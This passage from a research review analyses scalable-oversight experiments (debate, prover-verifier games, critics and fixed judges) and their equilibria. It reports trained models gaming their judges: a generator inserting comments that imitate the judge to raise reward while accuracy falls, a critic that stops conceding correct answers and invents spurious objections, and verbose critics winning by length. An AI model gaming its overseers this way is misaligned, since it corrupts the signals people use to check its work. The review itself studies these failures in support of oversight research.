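In that 2026 paper's model of this game, a sneaky searcher supplies evidence that is sufficient but difficult, and the answering model wrongly rejects it. Without this searcher, the only equilibrium is a trivial one with the easiest evidence. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes another method, RL-Tango, which trains a generator and verifier together because a verifier that sees only a fixed generator's poor samples may overfit.

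### Debaters with a fixed judge

In early work described in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained both debaters and judges. Later papers describe the result differently. Kirchner and colleagues write that the judges became more accurate, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, counts the work among studies that did not show a significant increase in judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find an increase when they trained debaters by self-play.

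These experiments used questions about stories. In the basic design, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the debaters have read the story and the judge hasn't. The debaters can support their arguments with verified quotes. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the trained debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Persuasive wrong arguments were therefore part of the design, and the results don't show whether debaters would argue for the truth if they could choose.

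Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer. When it trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Since the judge never learned, the generator was exploiting errors that stayed the same throughout training.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy, and adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without one and that figure. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

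The critic's own behavior looks more like pooling. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, which gave the judge useful information. But the critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it gained nothing by conceding. By late training it rarely conceded, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections still helped the judge by pointing to real gaps, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

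The critic could probably have revealed more. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic to classify solutions as correct or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. That reward favored honesty, so the obstacle may have been that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

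Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became more accurate even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that using a frozen critic worked no better than using none. But they report that Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of many samples instead of training the models, found little benefit from optimizing the critic.

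The gap between rewards on training questions and new questions was much smaller with a language-model judge than with an answer checker. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Persuasive tricks may therefore transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

### An uninformative equilibrium or unfinished training?

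Guan and Hou trained an estimator to give accurate probabilities for a prover's subclaims about a story, using stronger language models to supply the correct labels. They rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. They report that their agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative equilibria.

Their training curves look more like unfinished learning. The prover received an update only every fifth iteration, or 20 updates in a 100-iteration run. It hardly changed from the starting model, and its average reward stayed mostly negative, which would be unexpected if it had learned to exploit the estimator. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%.

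In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50%, even though it had the story and could have checked the subclaims itself. Without the story, that would be a sensible response to uninformative messages. The subclaims were often unrelated to the original claim, and the labels were noisy.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not due to insufficient scale, although they list small models and limited computing power among the study's limitations. They propose training the estimator on a fixed set of subclaims first. If it learned to judge them well, its earlier guesses near 50% would not have been an equilibrium.

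### Which predictions the runs support

In no run did a verifier clearly stop using informative messages during training. But theory predicts this when most answers are correct and the prover and verifier have common interests, and no run met those conditions. Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong examples. In Kim and Lee's experiment, half of the examples came from the faithful translator, which was right about 57% of the time. If the sneaky translator was always wrong, less than 30% of all examples were correct, and a verifier that ignored the arguments would have rejected everything.

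The evidence on cycling is limited as well. Kenton and colleagues had each version of one debater play against earlier and later versions of the other, 5% of the training run apart. Newer versions did better against the same opponent for about the first 40% of training, but then this pattern disappeared. In a steady cycle, each new version should keep beating slightly older opponents, so this is some evidence against one. The test would miss a cycle that repeats every 5% of the run, and matches between versions further apart in training would be more informative. The judge was also fixed, so the run doesn't test whether a prover's honesty and a judge's trust cycle around a hybrid equilibrium.

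To test how much starting behavior matters, Kenton and colleagues prompted the generator to give wrong answers. It learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. They also gave both debaters misleading prompts, this time with a weaker judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much as before.

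Since prompts don't change the payoffs, these runs should in theory have similar average rewards if they converge. The judges could still perform differently, because a judge can accept the same share of solutions while making more errors of both kinds. The four main debate runs reached similar peak accuracy, but they are a weaker test because they didn't repeat the same game. Three of them had different word limits, and the fourth used a different prompt.

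Kirchner and colleagues found similar training dynamics when they started from a model without extra mathematical training, but this doesn't show that the provers learned the same code. To test whether the starting model matters more than the random seed or the algorithm, researchers would have to vary all three and check whether each verifier can accurately judge solutions from provers in other runs.

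In research outside oversight, *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between several stable ways of cooperating as a main cause of instability in teams of language models. It adds an entropy term that makes the equilibrium unique under certain conditions, and reports average gains on reasoning and planning tasks of 4.3 percentage points with frozen models and 8.5 with fine-tuned ones. Higher scores alone don't show that the other teams had reached a worse equilibrium. A unique equilibrium can also be bad. In the two-state Lewis game, for example, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1/2 or more on every choice leaves pooling as the only equilibrium.

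Several predictions remain untested:

- No run has tested whether a fast judge stops listening when most answers are correct, or whether balancing the examples prevents this.
- No run has compared the codes that provers and judges reach from different seeds and different pretrained models.
- No run has used a game known to have only a hybrid equilibrium, so we don't know whether optimistic updates would reduce cycling in language models.
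- No run has trained the debaters in Li and colleagues' protocol to see whether Bob loses skill.

The first of these would be easy to test in Kirchner and colleagues' setup. One could remove the sneaky role, reward the prover for correct verdicts, make 90% of the verifier's examples correct, and then vary how fast the verifier learns.
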